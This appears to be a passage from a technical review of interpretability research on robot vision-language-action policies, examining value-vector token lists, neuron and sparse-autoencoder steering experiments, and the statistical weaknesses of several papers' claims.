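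They sampled ten vectors per layer at random, 180 from each model, and adopted the criterion of 4 out of 30. A pattern counted as non-semantic if a shallow rule explained it, such as words with the same first three letters, and as semantic otherwise. A list of action tokens counted as non-semantic. If a vector had several patterns, the one with the highest-ranked token determined its class. The appendix gives examples:

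| Model and layer | First tokens in the list | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, 3 | strick, campa, laun, increa, accla | No pattern |
| PaliGemma, 6 | pixabay, gettyimages, shutterstock, unsplash | Semantic: image websites |
| PaliGemma, 14 | mouse, keyboard, keys | Semantic: mice and keyboards |
| π0-FAST, 1 | Action tokens 701, 689, 706, 695 | Non-semantic: action tokens |
| π0-FAST, 14 | maneu, shenan, affor, impra, increa | No pattern |
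| π0-FAST, 15 | tough, strength, toughness, toughest | Semantic: strength |
| π0-FAST, 18 | javier, jorge, alberto, felipe | Semantic: given names |

Häon and colleagues report that the two models have similar proportions of value vectors with patterns, and similar proportions with semantic patterns. Robot training did not substantially change either proportion, although the policy outputs only action tokens.

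A sample of this size can rule out a collapse but not a moderate change. If half the vectors in each model had a pattern, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 10 percentage points. The count also has no random-vector baseline like the one for GPT-2. The criterion is easy to meet when a vocabulary contains several spellings of a word. The top tokens for one of the paper's vectors begin with "high", "High" and "HIGH", so a single word can supply three of the four tokens required.

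That the concepts survived is less surprising than it may seem. Training changes a value vector in proportion to the neuron's activation, because the gradient of the loss at one token position is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_i}=f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\,\mathrm{FFN}(x)}$$

If a neuron's activation stays near zero throughout the robot data, its value vector gets almost no gradient and can keep its old content. The vector for Spanish given names in the last layer of π0-FAST may be a leftover, since such names are of little use in controlling a robot arm. "Strong" may have survived in layer 15 for the same reason. The lists show that the original model's vocabulary is still in the weights, but they are not evidence that the policy reasons with it.

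The paper's introduction also claims that training rewired less than 25 percent of the feed-forward neurons for action prediction. The paper does not define "rewired" or explain how it got the figure, which depends heavily on the definition. Counting every value vector with at least one action token in its top 100 would include many by chance, while requiring 50 would include only vectors dominated by action tokens. Training started from PaliGemma's weights, so comparing each value vector with its original would show more directly how far it moved.

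### Action tokens in every layer

Häon and colleagues then counted how many of each value vector's top 100 tokens were action tokens in both OpenVLA and π0-FAST. In both policies, the share was highest in the last layer but at least a few percent in every layer. They infer that the policies "reason about and refine their control action predictions continuously" from the earliest computations, with no sharp transition from reasoning about the task to reasoning about control.

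Action tokens make up 0.8 percent of OpenVLA's vocabulary, so a random list of 100 tokens would contain 0.8 of them on average. For π0-FAST, the appendix shows action tokens numbered up to 1450, and PaliGemma's vocabulary has about 257,000 entries, so the average would be roughly 0.6 or more. The observed few percent is above both values, and with thousands of vectors in each layer, sampling error can't explain the excess.

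Very different networks could still have the same average. A layer would average 2.8 action tokens per 100 if 2 percent of its vectors listed only action tokens and the other 98 percent were at the chance level, or if nearly every vector listed two or three action tokens among its words. Häon and colleagues describe a mixture of words and actions at all layers, which fits the second case better. Their examples include both kinds of vector. The vector from layer 1 of π0-FAST has only action tokens in its top ten, while another combines four action tokens with "slow" and "slowly".

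### Could the excess predate robot training?

OpenVLA's action tokens overwrote the least used entries in Llama's vocabulary. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found a small group of value vectors in the upper layers that promote rare tokens in general. They suggest that these vectors keep the prediction unchanged, since it is often already final by those layers. If Llama has similar vectors, the entries that became action tokens may already have been common among the tokens promoted in its last layers, before any training on robot data.

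The example lists suggest that PaliGemma has similar groups. The word fragments "increa" and "accla" appear together in two lists with no recognizable pattern, one from PaliGemma's layer 3 and the other from layer 14 of π0-FAST. "Shenan" appears in the π0-FAST list and also in the list for a vector that Häon and colleagues selected for the word "high". These fragments share no meaning that would explain why they appear together. They may have similar unembedding rows, which would give them similar scores from any vector.

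Similar rows make tokens enter the lists in groups, but they raise the average number of action tokens per list only if more value vectors point toward the group than away from it. Longer rows raise that average even if the value vectors are random. Suppose that a vector's static scores follow a normal distribution. A token needs a score about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean to reach the top 100 of 32,000. If robot training made the action tokens' rows 20 percent longer than the others, their scores would spread 20 percent more widely. The average list would then contain nearly 3 action tokens instead of 0.8, with the same value vectors. The weights of OpenVLA are public, so the row lengths are easy to check.

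Häon and colleagues do not report the most useful control, which would be the same count for the same 256 vocabulary entries in the base model before robot training. If those entries already made up 3 percent of the lists in Llama, the figure for OpenVLA would not show that robot training had put actions into the early layers. If they made up 0.8 percent, training must have caused the increase, through the value vectors, the unembedding or both. Multiplying Llama's value vectors by OpenVLA's unembedding would then separate the two causes, because any excess that still appeared would come from the unembedding.

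This control would also help with the layer-1 example. Eight of its ten highest-ranked action tokens have numbers between 684 and 719. Action tokens chosen at random would be unlikely to cluster this closely, but the cluster could come from robot training or from a similarity these vocabulary entries already had in PaliGemma.

### What a neuron could write and what it does write

Even if the control showed that robot training had added action tokens to the early value vectors, the inference about continuous refinement would still need evidence that the early layers use the unembedding's coordinates. Geva and colleagues noted in 2020 that projecting every layer in the same way "naïvely" assumes a shared space. They compared each value vector's top token with the word that followed the passage that most activated its neuron. In layers 1 to 10 of their Wikipedia model, the two almost never matched.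 From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random guess. Of the 100 vectors with the most confident top token, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. An early vector can therefore have a readable list of top tokens that is unrelated to the model's next word.

Action tokens in the value vectors of early layers may also represent earlier actions rather than predicted ones, because the input at most positions that predict an action is itself an action token. An early-layer neuron could respond to that token and strengthen its representation so that later positions can attend to it. PaliGemma, the backbone of π0-FAST, uses the same table for its input vectors and its unembedding, so a value vector that restated an input action token would decode to that token even if the neuron played no part in predicting the next action.

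To refine a movement, a value vector also has to favor some action bins over others. A vector that adds the same amount to all 256 action-token scores makes an action more likely than a word, but it doesn't affect whether the hand moves left or right. It increases the action-token mass $m_\ell$ and leaves the distribution over bins, $q_\ell$, unchanged. The top-100 list of such a vector could still consist entirely of action tokens.

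Even a clear preference for one bin is ambiguous, because OpenVLA uses the same 256 tokens for all seven action dimensions. For example, one vector in layer 14 has "up" as its first token and the action token for 0.428 as its second. This action token could mean an upward movement at the position that predicts vertical translation, but at other positions it stands for a sideways displacement, a rotation or a gripper setting. Words such as "up" suggest a direction, but only the position at which the neuron is active determines what the action token would do. In π0-FAST, the position is not enough, because a token's effect depends on the tokens before it.

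The most basic limitation is that a value vector contributes nothing when its activation is zero. In the Wikipedia model, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active for a typical input. That is still hundreds of vectors, and in at least 68 percent of cases, the top token of the block's total output was not the top token of any single value vector in the layer. The 2022 paper reports a similar loss of clarity in GPT-2. Ignoring very common words and punctuation, 36.7 percent of top tokens fitted a pattern for single value vectors, compared with 11.8 percent for complete block outputs.

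Testing the inference therefore means recording activations while OpenVLA controls a robot. For the final bin $b$ and a competing bin $c$, the direct contribution of one feed-forward block is proportional to

$$D_\ell=\sum_i f_i(x)\,(e_b-e_c)\cdot w_i$$

at the position that predicts the token. This is direct logit attribution split into neurons. If $D_\ell$ were usually positive in the first layers and grew steadily, the idea of early and continuous refinement would have good support. If it stayed near zero until layer 25, the early action tokens would be a possibility in the weights that the policy rarely uses. Values near zero would not prove that the early layers are irrelevant to the movement, because they can locate the cup and leave the choice of bin to later layers.

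### What fine-tuning on one robot changes

Policies like π0-FAST usually need further training for a particular robot. Häon and colleagues compared the general π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID, a large dataset of robot manipulation recorded in many real environments. For each token they counted how often it appeared in the value vectors' top-100 lists in each version, and tested the difference with a two-proportion z-test. Both versions have the same number of list places, and any single token fills only a tiny share of them. If a token appears $n_0$ times before and $n_1$ times after fine-tuning, the statistic is then approximately

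$$z\approx\frac{n_1-n_0}{\sqrt{n_0+n_1}}$$

The largest changes in either direction were almost all in action tokens. In the general policy, the action tokens occurred about equally often, but after fine-tuning some were much more frequent and others rarer. Häon and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly makes it easier for the policy to produce the action tokens its new tasks require and harder to produce the rest. This seems plausible, since the robot's typical movements determine which FAST tokens occur in the data. Comparing each token's change with its frequency in the DROID actions would test this conclusion directly.

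Words changed much less. The 200 most common tokens in the DROID instructions appeared 1.2 times as often after fine-tuning, with an average $z$ of 1.0. A token that went from 50 lists to 60 would have the same ratio and a $z$ of 0.95, well below the usual threshold of about 2. The increase is still interesting because the policy learns to output only actions. Häon and colleagues suggest that having words in the instructions may help preserve them in the value vectors. Some tokens became rarer, which they attribute to the general policy's training instructions. Those tokens may have been even more common there, but Häon and colleagues had no access to that data.

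Some of the increase could have a simpler explanation, because PaliGemma uses the same table for embedding and unembedding. The instruction words are inputs during fine-tuning, so training can adjust their rows in the table. Those adjustments change the words' static scores for every value vector, even if the vectors themselves stay the same. Projecting both sets of value vectors through one fixed table would show how much of the increase remains.

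### Single neurons or sparse autoencoders

Häon and colleagues considered using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of single neurons. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It can separate concepts that are spread over several neurons, but it has to learn its dictionary from recorded activations, whereas value vectors are already in the weights. Robot datasets are small compared with text datasets, and an SAE trained on them may miss concepts that the policy retained from its original training but that rarely occur in robot tasks.

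Training SAEs need not take a prohibitive amount of data. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes more than 520 SAEs for robot policies, each trained on 500,000 activation vectors from about 10,000 forward passes. Coverage is the harder problem, since a dictionary learned from kitchen tasks is unlikely to include features for given names. SAEs also reproduce activations imperfectly. The ones for OpenVLA explained 87 to 96 percent of the variance, yet they led to the 0 percent success rate mentioned earlier at every layer except the last. The value-vector decomposition is exact, so it adds no reconstruction error.

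A single neuron can mix several meanings. One vector that Häon and colleagues chose for "low" has "low", "medium" and "high" near the top of its token list, so it may encode a position on a scale or the idea of a level rather than lowness. Another combines "low" with the names Darío and Valentín, and a third combines it with programming terms such as "fillType" and "PerformLayout". The selection criterion allows these mixtures because only 4 of the 30 tokens have to fit the concept. When such a neuron is active, its name describes only part of what it adds to the residual stream.

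SAEs don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the difference in interpretability is small. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that some SAE features in robot policies encode general movements without a clean verbal meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models in Simulation*, a Berkeley student project by Roychowdhury, Pagdanganan and colleagues, compared the two approaches directly on π0.5 by measuring the cosine similarity between the directions for "open" and "front". The students expected an SAE fine-tuned on robot data to separate the two concepts better than clusters of value vectors did, but found the opposite. However, the test covered only one pair of concepts, and a low similarity is weak evidence of clean meanings, because two random directions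 in a space of 2,048 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02.

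## Steering a robot through its value vectors

A neuron with "slow" at the top of its token list may have no effect on the robot's speed. To test for an effect, Häon and colleagues forced such neurons to be active and measured the robot's movement, using OpenVLA in simulation and π0-FAST on a physical arm. This is a form of steering, which changes a policy's behavior at run time without changing its weights.

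### Fixing a few neurons at a constant

The method has four steps:

1. Pick a concept, such as "slow", and find a set $S$ of neurons whose value vectors have matching words near the top of their token lists.
2. Pick a number $\alpha$, the strength.
3. On every forward pass, replace the activation of each neuron in $S$ with $\alpha$ and let all other neurons behave normally.
4. Let the later layers process the altered residual stream, and execute the action tokens that come out.

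With $f_i(x)$ for a neuron's normal activation and $w_i$ for its value vector, the output of a feed-forward block changes by

$$\Delta=\sum_{i\in S}\big(\alpha-f_i(x)\big)\,w_i$$

The strength is therefore the neuron's new activation, and the size of the push depends on the activation the neuron would have had without steering. The table shows this with invented activations for one neuron.

| Normal activation | Change at strength 2 | Change at strength 10 |
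|---|---|---|
| −1 | +3 | +11 |
| 3 | −1 | +7 |
| 12 | −10 | −2 |

Fixing a neuron's activation at 2 to steer toward "slow" pushes away from "slow" whenever the activation would otherwise be above 2. It also stops the neuron from responding to its input, so a neuron that normally becomes active only near fragile objects would be equally active at every control step.

Strengthening the "slow" cluster can change the robot's movements in two ways. The value vectors may directly raise the scores of certain action tokens through the unembedding. This could well happen, since one vector in the physical robot's "slow" cluster has four action tokens among its top ten. Alternatively, a later layer may respond to the direction that represents "slow" and produce smaller movements. Only the second mechanism would show that the policy connects the word with the movement. Computing the cluster's direct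 contribution to the action-token scores would help distinguish the two, but Häon and colleagues do not report it.

The difference between the paper's GELU gate (GEGLU) and Llama 2's documented SiLU gate (SwiGLU) does not affect the main method, which overwrites the finished activation. Häon and colleagues also tried a variant on OpenVLA that fixes only the input to the gate:

$$\tilde f_i(x)=\mathrm{GELU}(\alpha)\,(k_i\cdot x)$$

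With SiLU the first factor would be 1.76 instead of 1.95 at a strength of 2, and at a strength of 10 the two values would be almost equal. The second factor is a bigger concern because it still depends on the input, so the variant pushes away from the concept whenever $k_i\cdot x$ is negative. In exploratory runs the variant performed about as well as the main method. Either the second factor was usually positive for the chosen neurons, or the direction of the push mattered less than it should if the method works by steering toward a concept.

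### Selecting by hand or by nearest neighbors

For the physical robot, Häon and colleagues selected neurons by counting keywords among the ten highest-scoring tokens of each value vector. For each cluster, they took the six vectors with the most matches. The keywords for one task were "low" and "high". For the other, they were "slow" and "safe" for slow movement, and "fast" and "risk" for fast movement. As a result, half of the "slow" vectors are for "safe", and two of the six "fast" vectors are about risk. One of the six "high" vectors also has "low" in its top ten.

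In simulation they chose the "fast" and "slow" clusters by hand too, but found the "up" clusters automatically. The automatic method represents each value vector by its five highest-scoring tokens. With $l_j$ for the score of token $j$ and $e_j$ for that token's row in the unembedding, the representation is

$$\mathbf{e}^{(i)}=\sum_{j\in \text{top 5}}\mathrm{softmax}(l)_j\;e_j$$

A nearest-neighbor algorithm groups vectors whose representations point in similar directions and averages the representations in each group. The group whose average is closest to the unembedding row for "up" becomes the "up" cluster.

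The cluster of ten value vectors that this method found in OpenVLA looks convincing. "Up" or "up" comes first in all ten lists, and several contain hardly anything else. However, one list has "left" in second place, and another ends with "Down".

### Fast against slow in simulation

The simulated tests used a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, a suite of ten long tasks also called LIBERO-10. Häon and colleagues ran every task ten times per setting, with clusters of 10 and 20 neurons and strengths of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 20. On average, the robot's hand moved 27.73 percent further with the "fast" clusters than with the "slow" ones. The largest difference in any setting was 148.54 percent.

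These figures compare a robot steered with the "fast" cluster to one steered with the "slow" cluster. The "fast" robot would move about 28 percent farther even if "fast" had no effect on movement and "slow" cut it by 22 percent. The same gap could also appear if both clusters slowed the robot and "slow" did so more. The paper reports conditions with no steering and with random neurons only for the physical robot, so the simulation results don't establish whether "fast" made OpenVLA faster.

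The size of the effect also varied widely. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, ranged from −0.091 to 1.419. The negative value means that the "fast" cluster produced slightly less movement than the "slow" one in at least one comparison. Häon and colleagues describe the range as a consistent directional influence, which fits the upper end of the range much better than the lower end.

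They also report that all ten matched comparisons were significant at $p<0.001$, although two cluster sizes and six strengths make twelve settings. (Ten is the number of tasks, so they may have compared task by task.) It is hard to see how an effect of −0.091 could pass that test. If $d$ uses the spread of the paired differences, the test statistic is

$$t=d\sqrt{n}$$

and reaching $p<0.001$ with $d=0.091$ takes about 1,300 pairs. Each setting had only 100 rollouts. With 100 pairs, the result would be significant only if $d$ used the ordinary spread of the two conditions and their displacements had a correlation of about 0.96. A likelier explanation is that the test counted individual control steps. Successive steps in a rollout resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes small differences look much more certain than they are.

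More displacement doesn't necessarily mean better control. A robot that misses the pot and keeps searching for it covers more distance than one that grasps it at once. The paper reports no task success rates, so we can't tell how often the steered robot still completed its tasks. Even without steering, OpenVLA succeeded in only 55 to 58 percent of runs in a later experiment on the same suite.

### "Up" in early and late layers

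In a second simulated experiment, Häon and colleagues took "up" clusters from the first 16 layers of OpenVLA, from the last 16, or from all 32. They combined three cluster sizes with the same six strengths and measured the hand's average displacement along the Y axis.

| Source of the "up" cluster | Mean displacement |
|---|---|
| Early layers | 0.007 |
| Late layers | 0.086 |
| All layers | 0.098 |

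The late clusters had a much larger effect than the early ones, and adding the early layers to the late ones made almost no difference ($d=-0.062$). The appendix suggests that this is because the "all layers" and "late layers" conditions were almost the same experiment, at least at this cluster size. Häon and colleagues number OpenVLA's value vectors layer by layer, so the appendix's list shows which layer each vector comes from. In the example cluster of ten for the full model, one vector comes from layer 14 and the other nine from layers 21 to 30.

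The method selects neurons by their token lists, which are least reliable in early layers, so the weak result for the early clusters does not show that early layers are a bad place to intervene. In the language models discussed earlier, interventions worked best at layers 2 to 8, but those interventions used vectors computed from the models' behavior on examples.

The measured axis is also a problem. LIBERO's simulator normally uses z for the vertical direction and y for a horizontal one. If the paper's Y follows that convention, the experiment measured sideways movement in response to "up". The "up" cluster could in principle affect sideways movement, because the sideways dimension uses the same action tokens that the cluster promotes.

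### A toy penguin and a toy seal

The physical experiments used a UR5 arm with two cameras. π0-FAST's training data did not include this set-up, so Häon and colleagues fine-tuned the policy separately for two tasks. In the first, the robot puts a toy penguin in a basket. The policy was trained on 75 episodes, 25 each with a low, medium and high path, all with the instruction "place penguin in basket". In the second, the robot puts a toy seal on a blue or a white plate. This task had 120 training episodes, 20 for each combination of plate and slow, medium or fast movement. The instructions named the plate but not the speed.

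The policy had seen low and high paths but had no labels for them, so it could connect the word "low" with a low path only through what it had learned earlier. The experimenters then fixed the activations of the six neurons in each cluster at 10 and compared the result with three baselines: no steering, six random neurons at the same strength, and extra words in the instruction, as in "low place penguin in basket". They ran ten rollouts per condition.

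In the penguin experiment, the robot executed the steered actions, and the maximum height of the robot's hand was measured. Steering with the "low" cluster produced the lowest paths of all conditions, while steering with the "high" cluster had little effect on the paths.

For the seal, all variants of the policy processed the same images in parallel, which made the comparison fair, but the robot executed only the unsteered action. Each variant's movement was measured as the average distance between successive positions in its predictions. The policy predicted the smallest movements when steered with the "slow" cluster, while steering with the "fast" cluster again resembled no steering. Because the robot never executed the slower actions, it is unknown whether a steered policy would still deliver the seal if it controlled the arm and its own movements changed the images it received.

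Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" failed because the policy's normal movement already counts as high and fast. But only a third of the training episodes were high, and only a third were fast. A policy that reproduced the medium path could still have moved much higher. Comparing the policy's unsteered height with the heights in the three groups of demonstrations would test the explanation.

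Both successful interventions reduced movement, one by lowering the lift and the other by shortening the steps. A cluster that merely weakened the arm's movements would have produced the same results. Intervening on random neurons changed little, which is evidence against this explanation. However, the experiments used only one random set of six neurons, so they don't show how often another random set would have lowered the path or shortened the steps.

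The clusters also differ in depth. PaliGemma has 16,384 neurons in each of its 18 layers. If the appendix numbers them in order, the "low" cluster includes a vector from layer 1 and the "slow" cluster includes vectors from layers 5 and 7, while all twelve vectors for "high" and "fast" come from layers 15 to 17. A change in an early layer passes through more of the later layers, so it has more chances to affect the output. Depth alone probably doesn't explain the results, since six random neurons would usually include several early ones. But random neurons drawn from the same layers as each cluster would have been a better control.

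Steering also had a stronger effect than the added words. The comparison is biased toward steering, however, because the fine-tuning instructions never contained words for height or speed, so the policy had not recently been trained to act on them.

Häon and colleagues list some of these weaknesses as limitations. The clusters group vectors with similar tokens rather than similar behavior, so one cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". The meaning of a value vector also shifted between models, between tasks and over time, so a vector for "up" in one setting might do something else in another. They also note that they do not fully understand how fine-tuning affects steering, and that they tested only pick-and-place tasks with an arm.

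### Color words and chips

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) independently tested the method in an appendix to *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They used π0.5 on a physical Mobile ALOHA arm that had learned to approach either a red or a yellow cluster of chips. For each color, they selected six value vectors using seed words such as "crimson" and "scarlet", or "gold" and "amber". They applied these at a strength of 10, as Häon and colleagues had done, and kept the instruction "Approach the chips." Each condition had ten rollouts with balanced layouts, and the score was the difference between the hand's closest distances to the two clusters.

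The steering did not consistently move the arm toward the chosen color, and its results overlapped with those of six random vectors. Naming the color in the instruction worked better, whereas on the UR5 steering had worked better than instructions. A plausible reason is that the ALOHA policy was trained on instructions that named colors, while the UR5 policies were never trained on instructions that named a height or a speed.

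The test shows that value vectors can yield a clean list of color words without controlling the robot's choice of target. It does not refute the earlier result, because a color determines which object the robot approaches, while "low" and "slow" affect how it carries out one movement. π0.5 also produces its movements in a separate action expert, so a value vector in its language model cannot directly raise the score of an action token.

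### A robot that turns left

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode et al., 2026) applied value-vector steering to DualVLN, a policy that follows written directions to guide a robot through a building. DualVLN's language model outputs arrow symbols for movements, and a diffusion policy turns the language model's internal state into a path.

They first counted the value vectors that had particular tokens among their top 20, both in DualVLN and in Qwen2.5-VL, the model its training started from. Häon and colleagues had not reported this comparison for action tokens. Vectors for the words "forward", "left" and "right" remained after training, although DualVLN no longer outputs these words. Vectors for the arrow symbols became more common, especially in the last layers. For arrows, the comparison supports the idea that training adds output tokens to the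 value vectors mainly near the end of the network.

Makowski and colleagues steered with neurons that had a word for the concept in their top 20. They fixed the neurons for the wanted movement at 10 and, according to their formula, those for the opposite movement at −10.

| Steering | Forward | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward "forward", away from "turn" | +3.2% | −0.8% | −19.3% |
| Toward "left", away from "right" | +0.8% | −3.0% | +7.8% |

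Every change the steering targeted has the expected sign. But suppressing "turn" should affect turns in both directions, and right turns hardly changed. The experiment covered only five episodes, and Makowski and colleagues report neither a random-vector control nor a success rate for it, so a few unusual left turns could account for much of the table.

The same paper reports a rise in real-world success from 37.2 to 74.4 percent, but this came from a different method, not value vectors, and a different policy, AwareVLN. That policy sometimes reasons in words before it acts, and it did so less often with an unfamiliar camera. The researchers took the policy's average activations when it reasoned, subtracted its average activations when it acted directly, and added the difference to the residual stream at one layer. At the highest strength, this raised the share of decisions with explicit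 reasoning from about 3 to 100 percent, while random vectors never raised it above 3 percent. In the real building, an operator applied the steering only after the unsteered robot had failed, and the 74.4 percent includes both attempts. Some of these trials might also have succeeded on a second attempt without steering.

### Do 256 bins prevent interventions?

Researchers can also steer a single feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), raising or lowering it as Häon and colleagues did with a neuron. Below, $h$ is a layer's vector, $z$ is the list of its active features, and $\hat h$ is the SAE's approximation of $h$, rebuilt from $z$.

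According to the 2026 workshop abstract of *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, "discrete 256-bin tokens prevent SAE intervention", with 0 percent success compared with 99.2 percent for continuous outputs. None of the three policies named in the abstract (π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT) outputs 256-bin tokens. The 0 percent comes from the original OpenVLA and the 99.2 percent from OpenVLA-OFT, its continuous counterpart, as an appendix in the current version of the paper explains. The current abstract no longer includes the claim, but the appendix keeps it under a similar heading and adds an exception for the last layer.

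In the experiment that gave 0 percent, the researchers replaced $h$ with $\hat h$ without changing any feature to steer the robot, so the approximation error ruined the policy. They attribute the failure to small errors that push OpenVLA into the wrong bin, after which each wrong bin affects the remaining tokens of the same command.

Jin and colleagues found nearly the same failure with their own SAEs. They count layers from 0, so layer 31 is OpenVLA's last. Without an SAE, OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO was 68.0 percent.

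| Layer of OpenVLA | Variance the SAE explained | Features in use | Success with the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| 24 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| 31 | 99.5% | 8.0% | 34.8% |

The failed robots usually predicted almost no movement and then stayed still. OpenVLA's only visual input is the current image, so if the robot doesn't move, the model gets the same image and makes the same prediction again. π0.5, by contrast, succeeded at least 95 percent of the time at every layer tested.

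Two papers therefore show that OpenVLA performs badly with these approximations, but it is less certain that the bins are the reason. In the deeper layers, only 3 to 8 percent of the SAE's features ever became active, and a few very large coordinates can make the explained variance overstate the quality of the approximation. Models with continuous outputs can fail too. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 80 percent of rollouts when the SAE processed each token separately, but in only 7 percent when it averaged over the tokens first. That collapse disappeared when the researchers wrote back only a correction to the vector instead of replacing all of it. The output format was the same, so the method of insertion also matters.

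### Single features that lower OpenVLA's success

Jin and colleagues avoid the approximation error in their actual interventions. If $z'$ is the list of features after the edit and Dec the part of the SAE that rebuilds the vector, they compute

$$h'=h+\mathrm{Dec}(z')-\mathrm{Dec}(z)$$

If no feature is changed, $h'$ equals $h$ exactly. Setting one feature to zero removes only that feature's contribution from the stream and keeps everything the SAE failed to capture. Value-vector steering has the same advantage because it doesn't change the other neurons.

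The researchers used the robot's movement instead of token lists to choose which features to test. One algorithm marked the points where a straight line no longer approximated the hand's path, and another grouped similar moments from different rollouts into events such as a grasp or a release. The researchers then ranked features by how sharply their activity changed around these events. At layer 31, they switched off the top five features for each LIBERO suite, one at a time.

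| Feature switched off in OpenVLA | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 68.0% |
| Random | 68.7% |
| Highest average activity over the task | 63.5% |
| Highest average activity near events | 63.8% |
| Sharpest change at events | 48.8% |

Each ranking covers about 1,000 rollouts, so a drop of 19 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Three of the five features accounted for nearly all of the drop. Even in rollouts that succeeded both with and without the edit, switching off an event feature moved the path by 4.47 cm on average, compared with 1.84 cm for a random feature.

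These results do not conflict with the 0 percent in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. That paper tested whether OpenVLA still works when an entire layer is replaced with an imperfect copy, and Jin and colleagues confirmed that it mostly doesn't. The results here come from removing one component from an otherwise exact vector. Only the word "prevent" in the workshop abstract is wrong, since this kind of edit works on a policy with 256-bin tokens.

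This control is still limited. Only the final normalization and the unembedding follow layer 31, so the edit changes the action scores directly and is little evidence of how earlier layers form a movement. Jin and colleagues chose this layer because the approximation did the least harm there, although their edit would also have been exact at layer 16. The features were also not specific to a task. In a separate test on LIBERO-10, switching off a feature chosen for an event in one task lowered success on that task by 17.8 points and on a different task by 17.3 points.

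Milder edits had no measurable effect. When the researchers reduced the best event feature to 60 percent of its activity, OpenVLA succeeded in 72.5 percent of rollouts, compared with 72.0 percent without an edit. Since the robot executes only the top bin, a mild edit may change the scores without changing that bin. A drop in success shows that the policy needs a feature, but showing this is much easier than producing a specific change in behavior on demand.

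### Raising the hand with a feature

Jin and colleagues found a more direct counterpart to the "high" cluster in π0.5. They multiplied single features in layer 5 of the model's action expert by up to 2 and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. In two tasks, multiplying one feature by 1.5 raised the lift by 6.1 and 7.2 cm, and all 50 trials with these edits succeeded. This is stronger evidence than the UR5 results in one respect, because the robot moved higher than normal and still completed the task.

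However, the researchers found the feature behind the 6.1 cm increase by random sampling, not through their ranking. They also screened six features per task, and the best of six tends to look better than it is. A follow-up with a different feature and 30 fresh starting positions gave an increase of only 0.9 cm. Amplifying that feature did not raise the bowl at all when the instruction had nothing to do with manipulation, so it could adjust a lift the policy was already performing but not start one.

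### Replacing whole layers

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also describes a much stronger intervention. The researchers recorded a policy's activations during one task and wrote them into the same policy while it performed another. In π0.5, they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every time step. The movement resembled the recorded task more than the current one in 99.6 percent of cases, excluding near ties. With random vectors of the same length, the figure was 45.5 percent, about chance. A physical UR10e arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the experimenters moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

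The researchers conclude that the policy stores motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. But the last layers already contain most of the finished movement, so writing a recording into them should replay the recorded movement whatever the policy represents in earlier layers. The test with the displaced object shows that the last layers do not correct the recording for the new scene. It can't show whether the policy would have found the object if the researchers had intervened in earlier layers, before the movement was complete.

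Another edit in the same paper comes closer to steering by meaning. The researchers gave the policies no instruction and instead changed the language model's activations at the positions where the instruction would normally be. This restored correct task selection in four of five policies, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. The fifth policy, OpenVLA-OFT, did not respond. It is the closest relative of OpenVLA in the study and has no separate action expert.

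The paper also treats the failed color steering by Jin and colleagues as expected, because it holds that changing a goal requires editing the pathway that selects the goal. But the color vectors were in π0.5's language model, which is that pathway. The failure therefore has more to do with how the experimenters chose the vectors than with where they applied them. The successful edits targeted a particular task at the instruction positions, whereas the color vectors came from a list of words.

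## Whether the policy uses what can be decoded

Value vectors that decoded to a clean list of color words gave no control over which chips π0.5 approached. Similarly, a middle layer of OpenVLA may decode to the final action bin, or a probe may recover the requested cup from that layer, even if the robot would have moved the same way without that information.

### From a reading to a cause

To claim that a layer's content drives the robot, a researcher needs five premises:

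1. The decoded quantity matches the final command, or something that causes it, more often than chance.
2. The layer represents that quantity itself and not just something that usually accompanies it.
3. Later layers respond to this content.
4. Their response survives to the last layer and changes the executed command.
5. The changed command changes what the robot does over the whole task.

Decoding tests only the first premise. The second premise is false if the content is a by-product of something else, the third if later layers ignore the content, and the fourth if they overwrite it.

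Decoding a feature more accurately doesn't show whether the policy uses it. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, which are (1, 1) whenever the cup is on the right and (−1, −1) whenever it is on the left, and the later layers use only the first. A probe on the second coordinate predicts every movement correctly, but changing that coordinate from 1 to −1 doesn't affect the robot, while changing the first reverses the movement. More images can't show which coordinate the policy uses, because the two are equal in every scene and only an edit can make them differ.

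The logit lens differs from a probe in one respect. It reads along the unembedding, and whatever a layer leaves in the residual stream reaches the unembedding unless a later layer cancels it. With $s$ for the size of the final stream, the final margin between bins $b$ and $c$ splits into two parts:

$$z_b-z_c=\frac1s(w_b-w_c)\cdot h_\ell+\frac1s\sum_{j>\ell}(w_b-w_c)\cdot F_j$$

Suppose the first part is 0.5 at layer 12, so the lens ranks $b$ above $c$ there. If the later layers add 5.5, the reading was correct, but the policy would probably have chosen $b$ even without the 0.5. If they add −2, they outweigh the 0.5 and the policy chooses $c$. The reading at layer 12 is the same in both cases.

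### New instructions, same object

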